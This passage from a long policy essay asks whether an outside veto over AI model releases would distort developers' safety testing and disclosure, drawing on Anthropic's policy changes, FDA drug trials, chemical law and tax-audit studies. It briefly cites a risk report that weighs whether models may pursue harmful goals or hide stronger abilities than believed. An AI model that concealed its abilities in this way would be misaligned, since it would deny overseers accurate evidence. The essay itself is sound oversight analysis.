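| Basic chemical and biological weapons, May 2025 | Safeguards the company could build | Applied them without proof of danger |
| Next level for weapons and AI research, before February 2026 | Safeguards it could not build in time, or a pause | Removed the requirement before declaring either threshold crossed |
| Automated AI research, November 2026 | Security projects, closer monitoring and more reporting | Declared the threshold met |

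Anthropic was more willing to reach unwelcome conclusions when the consequences for it were smaller, as Karnofsky's argument predicts. But three decisions by one company can't establish the cause. Models had improved a great deal by November, so Anthropic might have made the same declaration under the old policy. It had also changed the definition of the threshold more than once. A company that sells shares can face lawsuits if it leaves an important risk out of its prospectus, and Anthropic had already warned investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. It may therefore have made the disclosure as much to avoid lawsuits as because the consequences of disclosing were smaller.

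Later that month, Anthropic slowed down even though its policy no longer contained the old pause. On November 30 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company had delayed starting to train its next model from November until January, by six weeks or more, to strengthen security first. Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model As Amodei Calls For Laws* (2026) reports these details from TechCrunch. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) describes the step as a pause in the general release of new advanced models.

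The delay counts against the view that competition makes it impossible for a single company to slow down. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, a report on the February rewrite, noted that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently expressed similar views. Mowshowitz promised in April to admit he had been wrong about Anthropic if it ever paused for an extended period at an important cost. Six weeks is probably too short to meet that test. The cost is also unclear, since *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Anthropic's shares rose on the news. Anthropic chose the timing, length and reason for this delay, but a developer stopped by a regulator might choose none of them.

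### From a self-imposed pause to a veto

Anthropic relieved the pressure on its assessors by changing the rule. Karnofsky began pushing for the change in February 2025 and got it a year later. A developer under a legal veto could lobby against the law but could not rewrite it, so the pressure would last longer and the developer would have more reason to try to shape the evidence instead.

However, the old pause bound only one company. Karnofsky thought that stopping alone would badly hurt Anthropic and do little discernible good for the public, because others would carry on. This gave conscientious employees a reason unrelated to profit to hope for reassuring results. A veto over all competitors would weaken that reason. It would also reduce the commercial loss from a bad result, because a rival with an equally dangerous model would have to stop too.

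An outside veto would not eliminate the risk of losing customers to competitors. If two developers faced the same standard and only one passed, that one would gain customers while the other made repairs. A national veto might not reach foreign developers, and some domestic ones might try to evade it. In a June 2026 blog post quoted by Quartz (2026), Anthropic argued that companies can hide training runs far more easily than countries can hide missile silos. It called the incentive to quietly break a joint pause "enormous", because whoever continued could take the lead.

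Anthropic also had no outside reviewer. It wrote the thresholds, ran the tests and judged the results, so a slanted assessment was unlikely to be exposed. A competent reviewer would make exposure more likely. But the developer would no longer decide how to interpret an ambiguous result, when to act on it or whether the threshold still made sense. Anthropic made that last decision itself in February 2026, when it replaced two thresholds for AI research with one. A developer that can't make these decisions has more to lose from a bad result, and so a stronger incentive to hide or soften it.

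The case shows that assessments can be distorted even in a company with many safety-minded staff and a rule it wrote for itself. It doesn't show whether an outside veto would distort them more or less than Anthropic's own pause did. Covering all competitors should reduce the distortion, but taking control away from the developer should increase it. Which effect is larger probably depends on how well the reviewer can check the evidence.

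### Risk reports or safety cases?

Karnofsky's remedy separates the description of risk from the decision about what to do. Ryan Greenblatt argues more broadly for that separation in *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases*. He wants AI companies to compile all the significant evidence about their current and near-future risks. The report would cover incidents, broken commitments, interviews with employees and dangers the company lacks the evidence to rule out. Outside experts without conflicts of interest would review it and say publicly whether the company had removed anything important.

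Greenblatt thinks that making a safety case requires researchers to argue that a model is safe, which affects what they notice and believe. He expects an emphasis on safety cases to make employees less likely to look for evidence of danger. In his view, the effect is worse because a company that failed to produce a good safety case would very likely publish a bad one instead of stopping. He also considers current safety policies so weak and vague that checking whether a company has complied with them would reveal little.

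Greenblatt himself sets out the main objection. Companies can hide bad evidence or avoid looking for it. If nobody has to prove safety, the public may hear that there is no compelling evidence of risk, which sounds like permission to go ahead, whereas if companies must prove safety and can't, the natural conclusion is that they should stop. Greenblatt agrees that developers should bear the burden of proof once models are capable enough, but he doubts that a poor safety case would trigger strong action. As a compromise, he suggests that developers attempt a safety case and include it, with criticism, in the risk report.

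A commenter on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, doubted that renaming the document would make researchers write more about extreme dangers. Another reader objected to Greenblatt's idea that the full reporting duty could begin once AI substantially speeds up AI research, for instance by making algorithms improve 1.5 times as fast. There is no agreed way to measure that speedup, so companies could delay their reports for a long time.

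A third comment is the most relevant to a veto. The commenter wrote that the comparison looks quite different if someone actually evaluates the safety case and can restrict the developer when it falls short. Part of Greenblatt's argument depends on companies going ahead whatever the document contains. That assumption would no longer hold if a regulator had a veto, but the veto would also bring back the pressure Karnofsky described. Calling the document a risk report would not help much if the regulator could use it to refuse a release.

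Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) suggests that the two forms are closer in practice than in theory. Its chapter on models that might pursue harmful goals, much like a safety case, rests on eight numbered claims, most of which support the conclusion that the risk is limited. But some of the claims are modest. One is only that it is "somewhat unlikely" that training produced a certain hidden flaw, and the chapter lists ways it could be wrong, including that models may have stronger hidden abilities than Anthropic believes. A developer that needed a regulator's approval would have a reason to leave out qualifiers like "somewhat".

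### Disclosure when nobody could block a release

Developers were not fully candid even without a veto, so any loss of candor under one should be measured against what they already disclosed. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks that twelve companies published after a 2024 summit in Seoul, using 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% (Cohere) to 34% (Anthropic), with a median of 18%. A company that adopted the best practices already found across the twelve frameworks would have scored 51%, so the low scores don't only reflect how new the field is.

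Most of the companies used phrases such as "may consider" for important steps like pausing development, and often left unclear who had the final decision. Some had weakened earlier commitments without explaining why. Several measured risk relative to competitors, which would let standards fall across the industry together. Seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit. Stelling and colleagues judged documents, not behavior, so a company with a vague framework may still test carefully, but outsiders would have trouble telling whether it had kept its commitments.

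Even a reviewer without a veto can seem threatening to a developer, as Anthropic's explanation for its limited use of outside review shows. In February 2026, the company had little experience with such review beyond a partial pilot covering one of four types of threat. Karnofsky explained that a reviewer sees sensitive information and gains the credibility to criticize the company in public, and that Anthropic could not easily rebut unfair criticism without revealing secrets. He added that suitable reviewers were scarce, because many of Anthropic's employees have friends in AI safety organizations and could become major donors to them.

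Some of the vagueness may also be a response to law. Under California's SB 53, a large developer can be fined up to $1 million for violating its own framework. It can reduce that risk by following the framework or by making fewer commitments in it. Stelling and colleagues note that it is still unclear what counts as a violation.

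## Do firms test less when the results can block a product?

Drug companies have worked under an outside veto for decades, and they run many tests. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can keep a drug off the market, and a company can't avoid a bad result by skipping trials, because it needs them to get approval. For forty years, US makers of industrial chemicals could usually sell a new product without testing it, and most did little testing. The comparison suggests that how much companies test depends more on the burden of proof than on the power to block a product, but it is weaker evidence about how well they test.

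### How a drug reaches the US market

Before a company tries a new drug on people, it sends the FDA its laboratory and animal results and a plan for the first trial. Phase 1 trials give the drug to a small group, often healthy volunteers, to look for side effects and find a tolerable dose. Phase 2 trials look for early signs of benefit in patients. Phase 3 trials compare the drug with a placebo or another treatment in larger groups. The company can stop at any point, and often does.

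If the results look good enough, the company applies for approval. *Strategic Hypothesis Testing* (Hossain, Chen and Chen, 2025) describes the usual standard as two successful controlled trials, each with a result that would occur less than 5% of the time if the drug did nothing. A single large trial at several hospitals can be enough if the result is much stronger. When the FDA can't approve an application as it stands, it sends a complete response letter, which lists the problems and may recommend ways to fix them. The company can then run another trial and apply again, so a refusal often just delays approval.

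### Before and after 1962

Under a 1938 law, companies had to show the FDA evidence that a drug was safe, but not that it worked. They could start selling 60 days after filing if the agency didn't object, as American Nurse's *FDA marks 50 years of Kefauver-Harris amendment* recounts. Companies routinely sent doctors new drugs to try on patients. Without a comparison group, the results could not show whether the patients would have recovered without the drug.

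The 60-day rule put most of the burden on the reviewer, though a determined reviewer could shift it to the company. Frances Kelsey, a medical officer at the FDA, refused to approve the sedative thalidomide and kept asking for more data, when another official might have let the 60 days run out. In late 1961, after it became clear that the drug caused severe birth defects, the company withdrew its application, according to Global Health NOW.

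Congress responded in 1962 with the Kefauver-Harris Amendments, which required companies to prove through "adequate and well-controlled" studies that a drug was effective, and to wait for approval before selling it. According to Global Health NOW, the number of clinical trials exploded as a result. Many of the early trials were poor. Robert Temple, a senior FDA official, recalled in Quality Digest's *The Advancement of Controlled Clinical Trials* (2008) that most people did not know how to run a controlled trial when the law first required one. The FDA spent years working out what counted as good evidence.

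Controlled trials were already spreading through medicine, so the law probably doesn't explain all of the growth. But it explains why companies pay for trials whose results could block their own products. In the payoff model, a developer that earns nothing from an untested product has a reason to test it, and drug companies have behaved as the model predicts.

### Where drug testing stays thin

A drug company must show that a drug works for the use it wants to market, according to an FDA discussion of the 1962 law. Once the drug is on sale, doctors may prescribe it for other conditions, and the company earns money from those sales without running a trial. A trial might lead to a new approved use, but a failed one would give doctors a reason to stop prescribing the drug for that condition. For these uses, the company is in much the same position as an AI developer that is allowed to release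 a model without testing it.

Drug testing in children was long a similar case. Doctors could give children drugs that companies had tested only in adults, so companies had little reason to run separate trials. In 1997 Congress offered six extra months of market protection to companies that studied their drugs in children, and in 2003 it required such studies for many new drugs.

Companies also have little reason to compare a drug with a cheaper rival if beating a placebo is enough for approval. And they have less incentive to test a drug once they are allowed to sell it. The FDA approves some drugs for serious diseases based on early signs of benefit, such as shrinking tumors, but requires the company to run a later trial to confirm the benefit. Some companies took so long over these trials that in 2022 Congress let the FDA require them to be under way before approval.

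A reviewer of AI models that asks only about biological weapons and hacking should therefore expect plenty of evidence on those dangers and much less on others. A general-purpose model has far more possible uses than a drug, so the number of untested uses could be very large.

### What the regulator saw and what doctors read

Drug companies have often hidden bad results from doctors while reporting them to the FDA. The best-known evidence concerns antidepressants. In 2008 Erick Turner and colleagues compared the FDA's files on 12 of these drugs with the journal articles available to doctors. The files covered 74 trials with 12,564 patients, and about half were positive trials, meaning the drug clearly beat the placebo on the measure chosen in advance. All but one of the positive trials appeared in journals, according to *Effectiveness of antidepressants*.

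*Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner, Cipriani and colleagues, 2022) counts 37 older trials that the FDA did not judge positive. Journals reported only four of these in a way that agreed with the FDA, and published another 11 with conclusions that conflicted with the FDA's. Of all 74 older trials, 23 had results that stayed unpublished, according to *Adjustment for reporting bias in network meta-analysis of antidepressant trials*.

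Journal articles made antidepressants look more effective than they were. The average difference between the drug and placebo groups was 0.41 standard deviations in journal articles and 0.31 in the FDA's files.

The 2022 paper repeated the comparison for four drugs that the FDA approved between 2008 and 2013:

| | Older drugs | Newer drugs |
|---|---|---|
| Drugs | 12 | 4 |
| Trials in the FDA's files | 74 | 30 |
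| Negative trials that journals reported accurately | 4 of 37 (11%) | 7 of 15 (47%) |
| Average effect in journals | 0.41 | 0.29 |
| Average effect in the FDA's files | 0.31 | 0.24 |

Reporting had improved, though more than half of the negative trials were still unpublished or reported misleadingly. Turner and colleagues attribute much of the improvement to trial registries and laws on reporting results, but note that lawsuits and bad publicity may have caused some of it even without them. The sample is also small. When they counted only the doses the FDA had unambiguously approved, the exaggeration for the newer drugs disappeared.

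One of the newer drugs, vilazodone, shows why a reviewer needs the full list of trials. It had two positive trials, which its makers published, and five negative ones, which they did not. If a drug did nothing and each trial had a 5% chance of a positive result by luck, two out of two trials would be positive only 0.25% of the time, but at least two out of seven would be positive about 4.4% of the time. A doctor who read only the journals would have thought the evidence much stronger than it was. The FDA knew about all seven trials and approved the drug, and the agency's files suggest a small average benefit.

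The FDA's files are so complete because companies must report all their phase 2 and phase 3 trials to win approval. The agency also receives the plan for each trial before it starts, so a company can't easily hide the trial later or change what it was supposed to measure. Doctors could not require any of this. The comparison treats the FDA's files as the complete record, so it can't reveal anything that companies also kept from the agency. But it is evidence against the idea that people who can block a product necessarily hear less bad news than people who can't.

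The FDA's leverage probably helps it get evidence from firms. If an application lacks the necessary evidence, the FDA can decline to review it and send the firm a refuse-to-file letter. Chahal, Mukherjee and colleagues examined 103 of these letters in *Contents of US Food and Drug Administration Refuse-to-File Letters* (2021) and found that 84.5% of the reasons given were scientific deficiencies. A reviewer of AI systems could use the same power against a developer that left out its elicitation methods or its failed tests. But it would have more trouble than the FDA learning which tests the developer had run, because AI tests need no patients or hospitals.

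### What companies told investors about a refusal

Companies were also selective when they announced the FDA's decisions. Until recently the agency kept most complete response letters secret, so investors usually had only the company's account. Peter Lurie and other FDA researchers compared 61 letters from 2008 to 2013 with the companies' press releases (*Comparison of content of FDA letters not approving applications for new drugs*, 2015). The press releases matched 93 of the letters' 687 separate statements about what was wrong, or 14%.

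Companies issued no press release for 11 of the letters, and for another 13 the press release matched nothing in the letter. The FDA asked for a new trial of safety or effectiveness in 32 letters, and companies disclosed 19 of these requests. Seven letters reported higher death rates among patients who took the drug, but only one press release mentioned this.

Karst and Torrente, two lawyers who write about the FDA, objected in *Chipping Away at FOIA Exemptions* (2015) that the study didn't show how many of the 687 statements mattered to investors. They also accused the FDA of advocacy, because it wanted permission to publish the letters. Both criticisms are fair. Nobody would expect a press release to list every minor defect, but a higher death rate is not minor. Companies were even less forthcoming about refuse-to-file letters. Chahal and colleagues found that they disclosed 16 of the 103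 letters and 5% of the reasons.

In July 2025 the FDA published more than 200 complete response letters, though *Radical Transparency, Act II* (Wicks and Butler, 2025) pointed out that these were already public. The agency made a bigger change in September, when it released 89 letters about drugs it had not approved and promised to publish new ones promptly. Companies that misdescribed a refusal could now expect the published letter to contradict them. PharmaVoice reported that earlier releases had revealed differences between what Corcept Therapeutics told investors about a rejected drug and what the FDA had written.

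Analysts in BioSpace's *FDA's CRL transparency policy is boosting biopharma accountability* think companies have become more forthcoming, though one of them, Ritu Baral, had not seen a formal measurement of the effect. The article's example is Disc Medicine, which published its own letter in February 2026 when it announced that the FDA had refused its drug. A lawyer, Eva Temkin, argued at a conference in June that publishing letters on unapproved drugs violates the FDA's own rules. RAPS's *Expert* raises the concern that publication may also hinder discussion between companies and the agency. If so, the transparency policy would make companies less candid with the agency that reviews their drugs.

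The FDA's policy of publishing complete response letters may not last long enough to reveal its effects. The agency stopped publishing new letters in April 2026, after a petition on behalf of an unnamed drugmaker, and resumed in July (Life Science Leader, *An Incomplete Response*). In October it restated its commitment to disclosure (FDA, *Transparency Makes Modern Regulatory Science Stronger*, 2026), but by November 12 it appeared to have paused publication again (Liu, *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures*, 2026). The agency has asked Congress for explicit legal authority to publish (Craven, *Experts propose suggestions to improve transparency of FDA complete response letters*, 2026). The EU's drug regulator already publishes assessments of the drugs it refuses.

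### How the standard affects what companies test

A company also decides which products are worth testing. *Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* (Bates, Jordan and colleagues, 2024) shows how this decision depends on the approval standard and the money at stake. In the paper's example, a company knows whether its drug works, but the regulator doesn't. A trial costs $10 million, and a drug that doesn't work passes 5% of the time, while one that works passes 80% of the time.

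If a trial costs $10 million and a useless drug has a 5% chance of passing by luck, a company's decision to test that drug depends on how much approval is worth. At $100 million, the company would lose $5 million on average, so it doesn't run the trial. At $1 billion, it would gain $40 million on average, so it does. With 20 useless drugs for every useful one, 56% of approved drugs would then be useless. The regulator could remove the incentive to test useless drugs by cutting the chance of a lucky pass to 0.5%, because the company would again lose money on average.

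Real companies are usually unsure whether their drug works. Shi, Bates and Wainwright (2024), in *Sharp Results for Hypothesis Testing with Risk-Sensitive Agents*, point out that a company's decision to pay for a trial is evidence of its private beliefs. In the example, if approval is worth $100 million, a company expects to profit from a trial only if it thinks the drug has at least a 7% chance of working. If approval is worth $1 billion, the company expects to profit whatever it believes about the drug, so the regulator learns nothing from its application. AI developers are probably closer to the second case, because safety tests cost little compared with the revenue from a leading model. An easy test would therefore deter few developers from submitting a dangerous model.

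In Hossain and colleagues' model, the company also chooses the size of its trial. A company that knows its drug is worse than existing treatments but applies anyway runs the smallest trial the regulator allows. A large trial would almost certainly show that the drug is worse, but a small one could miss this by chance. A stricter standard keeps more of these weak drugs out of testing. It can also deter companies with good drugs for small markets, such as treatments for rare diseases, because the likely revenue doesn't cover the cost of the trials.

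In a 2020 study of a US trial registry, Adda, Decker and Ottaviani found that phase 3 trials reported statistically significant results more often than phase 2 trials. Companies legitimately drop drugs that do badly in phase 2, which explained almost all of the difference for large companies but only part of it for small ones. Small companies also reported noticeably more phase 3 results that narrowly met the 5% significance threshold than results that narrowly missed it. Some of them may have withheld or adjusted results that fell just short.

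How long a trial takes also affects what firms test. Budish, Roin and Williams found in 2015 that private investment in cancer research favors treatments for late-stage disease over early treatment and prevention. Patients with advanced cancer die sooner, so a trial can show sooner whether a drug extends life, and the company has more years left on its patent when it starts selling. One remedy they considered was accepting earlier signs of benefit in place of survival. AI models become obsolete much faster than drugs, so a developer that needed approval would presumably favor tests that take days and neglect dangers that appear only after months of use.

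### Tests that look for harm

Most of this evidence comes from tests of whether a drug works. A drug company has a reason to run these trials carefully, because sloppy measurement can hide a real benefit and prevent approval. In a safety test for dangerous abilities, however, sloppy work helps the AI developer by making the model look safe.

Drug safety is therefore a closer comparison than drug effectiveness, and its record looks less reassuring. Turner and colleagues mention their earlier finding that journal articles on the older antidepressants often reported serious side effects incompletely and in ways that were inconsistent with the FDA's information. Chemical regulation is closer still, because its tests are mainly meant to detect harm.

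The US Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 required a company to notify the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) at least 90 days before making a new chemical. The company had to hand over the safety data it already had but didn't have to produce new data. If the EPA did nothing, the company could go ahead. The agency generally needed some evidence that the chemical might be dangerous or that many people would be exposed before it could order tests, and without tests it often had little evidence of danger. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in 2005 that most notices for new chemicals included little test data.

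A developer in the payoff model behaves the same way when the reviewer has a veto and must prove danger. The EPA had ways to fill the gap, such as comparing a new chemical with similar ones scientists had already studied, and it sometimes negotiated restrictions. Many chemicals earn far less than a successful drug, so some companies might have skipped expensive tests under any rule that allowed it. The contrast between the two industries is strong evidence that companies respond to the burden of proof, but it can't show how much of the difference the burden explains.

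Congress changed the law in 2016. The EPA must now reach a decision on every new chemical before a company can make it. If the agency lacks the information to judge a chemical, it must restrict or forbid the chemical until the company supplies more. The agency can also order tests more easily. But Congress did not require a standard set of tests for every new chemical, so a company can still submit a notice with very little data.

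The EU went further in 2006 with REACH, its main law on chemicals, which has the slogan "no data, no market". A company that makes or imports at least one tonne of a chemical a year must register it and supply safety data, and larger quantities require more tests. Companies have filed a great deal of information as a result, but much of it has been poor. Reviews by EU and German authorities found many files that lacked studies or gave weak reasons for leaving tests out. For example, companies may use results from a similar chemical instead of testing their own, but some did so without showing that the two were similar enough.

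REACH makes such gaps easier to get away with because a company can sell a chemical once it has registered it with a formally complete dossier. Officials examine the contents of only some dossiers, often years later. Under US drug law, by contrast, a reviewer reads the evidence before anyone can buy the product. A duty to supply data can therefore lead to testing where there was none, without ensuring that the tests are any good.

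### Which rule the AI proposals resemble

| Rule | What happens if the company has tested nothing | Closest AI counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| US drugs, 1938 to 1962 | Without safety evidence, no valid application; no proof of benefit needed | None close; the voluntary 30-day review of June 2026 shares the short deadline |
| US drugs since 1962 | No sale | SAFE AI Act |
| US chemicals, 1976 to 2016 | Sale after 90 days unless the EPA acts | FRONTIER Act, if the government must prove danger |
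| US chemicals since 2016 | The EPA must decide first, but no fixed set of tests | MONITOR Act, if approval requires no fixed tests |
| EU chemicals since REACH | No sale above one tonne a year, but no prior approval | EU AI Act |

The EU AI Act is much like REACH in that suppliers must evaluate their models but can launch before the Commission has read the results. If AI developers behave like chemical companies, nearly all of them will probably submit documents, but some of those documents will contain weak tests. The Commission can also test models itself, which would help if it did so often.

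The SAFE AI Act comes closest to drug law, because a model would have to meet government standards first, and it goes further by placing government testers inside the company. Approval under the MONITOR Act could work like the 1962 drug law if the regulator must refuse a developer that brings too little evidence, or like the 2016 chemicals law if it need not. Under the FRONTIER Act, developers would have the same reason to avoid testing as chemical companies had under the 1976 law if officials had to show that a model was dangerous before blocking it and the system of evaluations was weak.

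Before 1962, according to an FDA history of clinical trials, bodies such as the American Medical Association's Council on Drugs set voluntary testing standards for medicines. AI developers' safety frameworks are similar, but the developers write them themselves, whereas the drug standards came from outside the companies.

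## Do firms write less down when outsiders can read it?

A company can run every test that a regulator requires and still keep its doubts off paper. Lawyers have long warned that people write less candidly when an adversary may read their notes. The best evidence comes from corporate tax, where US courts have considered this argument and a researcher has compared what companies recorded with what they did. Companies changed their records when the tax authority began to use them, but not simply by writing less.

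### Why a tax authority wants a company's own doubts

An independent auditor must check a public company's financial statements, including whether the company has set aside enough money for taxes it may still owe. Tax law is often unclear, so a company may claim a deduction that the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax authority, later rejects. The auditor reads the books and tax returns, asks managers about doubtful claims and often analyzes the worst case.

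The company needs documents to support its figure. In *United States of America v. Textron Inc. and Subsidiaries* (2009), Michael Boudin, a federal appeals judge, described how Textron, an aerospace and defense company, calculated its tax reserve. Textron listed each debatable item on its return, the amount at stake and the chance that the IRS would win a dispute over it. It multiplied the amount by the chance, so a $10 million item with a 60% chance of defeat would add $6 million to the reserve. For some items, Textron put the IRS's chance at 100%. The published accounts showed only the total reserve.

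Such a list is very useful to the IRS. Textron's return ran to more than 4,000 pages, and an examiner with the spreadsheet could go straight to the weakest claims and get an idea of how much the company might pay to settle each one.

### The argument about candor in court

The U.S. Supreme Court considered whether the IRS could obtain an auditor's tax papers in *United States v. Arthur Young & Co.* (1984). During a routine audit of Amerada Hess, an oil company, the IRS had found $7,830 in questionable payments from a "special disbursement account". It opened a criminal investigation and demanded the files of the company's auditor, Arthur Young. An appeals court refused to make Arthur Young hand over the tax papers, partly because companies might withhold information from their auditors if the IRS could read what the auditors wrote.

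The Supreme Court unanimously rejected that protection. Chief Justice Warren Burger wrote that an auditor can't simply accept what managers say, and can't give the accounts a clean opinion if managers hold back information about taxes. He reasoned that a responsible company would not risk losing a clean opinion to protect a doubtful deduction. In its later brief in *Textron Inc. v. United States*, the Department of Justice wrote that companies need a clean opinion to meet filing requirements and keep their shares listed.

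The Court expected companies to be candid with auditors because an auditor has something close to a veto. The argument is plausible, but the Court offered no data on how companies behave. It also agreed that full disclosure to auditors is desirable, and left Congress to decide whether that goal justified limiting the IRS.

In the Textron case, the IRS sought the company's own papers after finding nine deals that it regarded as a possible tax shelter. In each deal, a Textron subsidiary bought equipment from a foreign utility or transit operator and leased it back the same day. Textron had shown its spreadsheets to its auditor, Ernst & Young, but refused to show them to the IRS. It argued that they were work product, meaning material prepared for litigation, which an opponent usually can't demand.

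The appeals court ruled against Textron by three votes to two. Boudin wrote for the majority that the company had prepared the papers to support its accounts, not to fight a lawsuit. He reasoned that companies would keep preparing such papers carefully without any protection, because securities law and auditing rules required them. The government's brief argued that an auditor needs these papers even from a company that sets aside nothing, because the company has to show that it doesn't need to set anything aside.

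Judge Juan Torruella wrote in his dissent that the rules require a total and some evidence for it, but not a percentage for every item or the lawyers' notes behind each percentage. He argued that lawyers who know the IRS can read their doubts will be less likely to write them down. He cited the Supreme Court's 1947 warning that without protection "much of what is now put down in writing would remain unwritten".

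Both judges could be right, because they were thinking of different documents. A company has to keep whatever its auditor insists on seeing, but it can cut back on the notes and memos behind the figures. Neither judge had evidence of what companies did after losing protection.

### A tax form that changed the books

Some evidence comes from Schedule UTP (uncertain tax position), a form the IRS introduced in 2010 for corporations with at least $100 million in assets. They had to describe each federal tax position for which they had recorded a reserve in their audited accounts and rank the positions by size, but they did not have to state dollar amounts. Positions without a reserve rarely had to be listed, so a company could leave out a doubtful deduction if it persuaded its auditor that no reserve was necessary.

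Towery (2017), in *Unintended Consequences of Linking Tax Return Disclosures to Financial Reporting for Income Taxes*, combined confidential tax returns with public accounts. The conference version, presented in *Tax Uncertainty and Corporation Compliance* (Rupert, Towery and Duxbury, 2014), used 5,121 annual observations of companies from 2007 to 2011. Smaller companies did not have to file the form until 2012, so Towery could compare how larger and smaller companies changed after 2010.

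Large companies recorded lower reserves after the form was introduced, but they did not claim fewer tax benefits. Before 2010, they added more to their reserves each year than smaller companies did, even after Towery adjusted for other differences. In the conference estimates, the form removed nearly all of that gap. The federal tax that large companies paid fell by about 2.4 percentage points of book income relative to smaller companies, whereas it should have risen if they had given up doubtful deductions. Matt Smith, a Treasury economist who commented on the study, asked whether the change in reserves had mechanically affected book income. He also suggested comparing companies just above and just below the $100 million line, which would have been a cleaner test.

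Two earlier studies had also found that reserves fell, but the public accounts they used could not show whether companies had changed what they claimed on their taxes or only what they recorded. Towery could tell because the tax returns showed what companies claimed. Reserves also fell somewhat more at companies under continual IRS audit, which had the most reason to expect questions about anything they listed, but that difference was only weakly significant. *Does Schedule UTP Have Uniform Long-Run Effects on Corporate Tax Planning?*, which followed companies until 2013, also found that reported uncertainty fell while cash tax rates did not change.

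Companies that lowered their reserves were not necessarily reporting less honestly. *The Effect of Increased Private Tax Disclosure on the Relevance of Reserves* (Manlove, 2025) argues that they had been setting aside too much. Before the form, companies eventually used only 24% to 48% of their reserves to settle with tax authorities. Afterwards that share rose by an amount equal to 21% to 28% of its average, and companies still had enough in reserve. *Do Private Tax Disclosures Affect the Quality of Public Financial Reporting?* (Wu, 2022) also found that companies went from excessive reserves to adequate ones. Manlove cites evidence that some companies wrote more, improving the documentation behind their tax positions so they could defend them.

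Still, accounting rules already required companies to assume that the IRS would examine every position with full knowledge of the facts. If companies had followed that rule exactly, a new form should not have changed their reserves. The most likely explanation is that they had room for judgment and used it differently once a large reserve could attract an audit.

If AI developers' estimates of danger fell after an outside veto took effect, the drop would be just as hard to interpret. Their models might be safer, their earlier estimates might have been too cautious, or their staff might be understating the danger to avoid trouble. A reviewer could not tell from the developer's documents alone which of these explained the drop, and would need separate evidence, such as its own tests.

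### Companies that reported weaknesses too late

Section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires public companies to report serious weaknesses in their internal controls, the procedures that catch errors and fraud in their accounts. Rice and Weber (2011), in *How Effective is Internal Control Reporting under SOX 404?*, studied companies that later had to correct errors in their accounts caused by such weaknesses. Only 32.4% had reported a weakness while their accounts were wrong, and the share fell over time.

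Some companies may not have known about the weakness, so the figure doesn't separate those that failed to look for it from those that knew and didn't report it. But incentives seem to have affected reporting. Companies that needed to raise money were less likely to report, as were those that paid their auditors more for services other than auditing. Companies were more likely to report when the auditor had put in more effort, or when the auditor or managers were new. Because the study covers only companies that corrected their accounts, it can't show how often other companies hid weaknesses.

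Rice, Weber and Biyu Wu then looked at what happened to companies that had reported weaknesses early. Their sample was 659 companies that corrected their accounts between 2004 and 2010, according to the American Accounting Association's *Now further reason for doubt about SOX 404*. Of these, 134 had reported a weakness beforehand, and another 314 acknowledged one only when they made the correction.

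The companies that had given a warning were about 6% more likely than the others to face action by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), 5% to 10% more likely to face a class action and 15% to 26% more likely to replace a top executive. The researchers suggest that executives who have reported a weakness can't later claim that they were unaware of it. The researchers allowed for the size of the error, how long it lasted and the stock market's reaction, but the companies that gave a warning may have had worse problems in other ways.

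A more serious label can also discourage disclosure. In a 2019 study, Victoria Hansen found that corporate tax executives were less willing to disclose a control problem when it would count as a "material weakness", the most serious category. Even so, only 16.7% of those facing that label chose not to disclose the problem.

An AI developer could face the same penalty for recording an early warning. If it recorded a concern but released the model anyway, and an accident followed, the record would show that it knew about the risk. A developer that had never written the concern down would be easier to defend in court, even though its model was no safer.

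### What happens when someone inspects the auditors

Outside scrutiny can also lead to more bad news being reported. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects firms that audit US public companies and publishes some of its findings. From 2010, its inspectors paid special attention to audits of internal controls because regulators suspected that auditors were missing weaknesses.

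DeFond and Lennox (2015), in *Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?*, found that when inspectors criticized a larger share of an audit firm's control audits, the firm later found fault with more of its clients' controls. A client's predicted chance of an adverse opinion was 2.0% if its auditor was at the 10th percentile for the rate of criticized audits and 5.2% if its auditor was at the 90th. The comparison accounted for lasting differences between firms and for changes that affected all firms in a given year.

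DeFond and Lennox think it unlikely that auditors became more negative just to please the inspectors, because criticized firms became more likely to give adverse opinions to clients whose accounts really were wrong. Fees also rose at the large audit firms that the PCAOB inspects every year, which suggests that those firms did more work.

The inspectors' rule on missing records probably discourages auditors from leaving tests out of the file. An auditor who claims to have run a test but has no record of it must produce other persuasive evidence, and spoken assurances are not enough. An auditor who wants credit for a test therefore gains nothing by not recording it.

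Evidence from abroad is consistent with this. Some foreign governments kept PCAOB inspectors out. *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?* found that auditors the PCAOB could not inspect reported fewer material weaknesses than auditors it could.

Katharine Drake and colleagues found in 2015 that after the PCAOB criticized Deloitte's work on tax accounts, Deloitte's clients recorded larger reserves for uncertain tax benefits. Companies raised this figure when their auditor was under pressure to check it, but lowered it when recording it would show the IRS which tax positions to examine. What companies record seems to depend more on who reads it and what those readers can do with it than on whether any outsider sees it.

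Inspection results also depend on the inspector, however. In *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026), a commentator noted that inspectors found serious deficiencies in 20% of the audits they examined at the four largest firms in 2024, but only 8% in 2025. Meanwhile, the SEC had replaced nearly all the PCAOB's board members and cut its budget. The commentator doubts that audits improved so quickly and suspects officials removed findings at the firms' request, but admits this is speculation, because the law keeps the process secret. A body reviewing AI models could also come under pressure to soften its reports.

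### Google's chats and Meta's research

Google set many internal chats to disappear after 24 hours unless employees chose to keep them. In March 2023 James Donato, the judge in an antitrust case brought by the game maker Epic, found that Google had let employees decide which chats to save even though it had a duty to preserve evidence. He concluded that Google had intended to subvert discovery, the process by which each side obtains the other's evidence before trial. Google had defended its practice as reasonable, and in February 2023 it had agreed to save chats automatically for employees covered by the duty.

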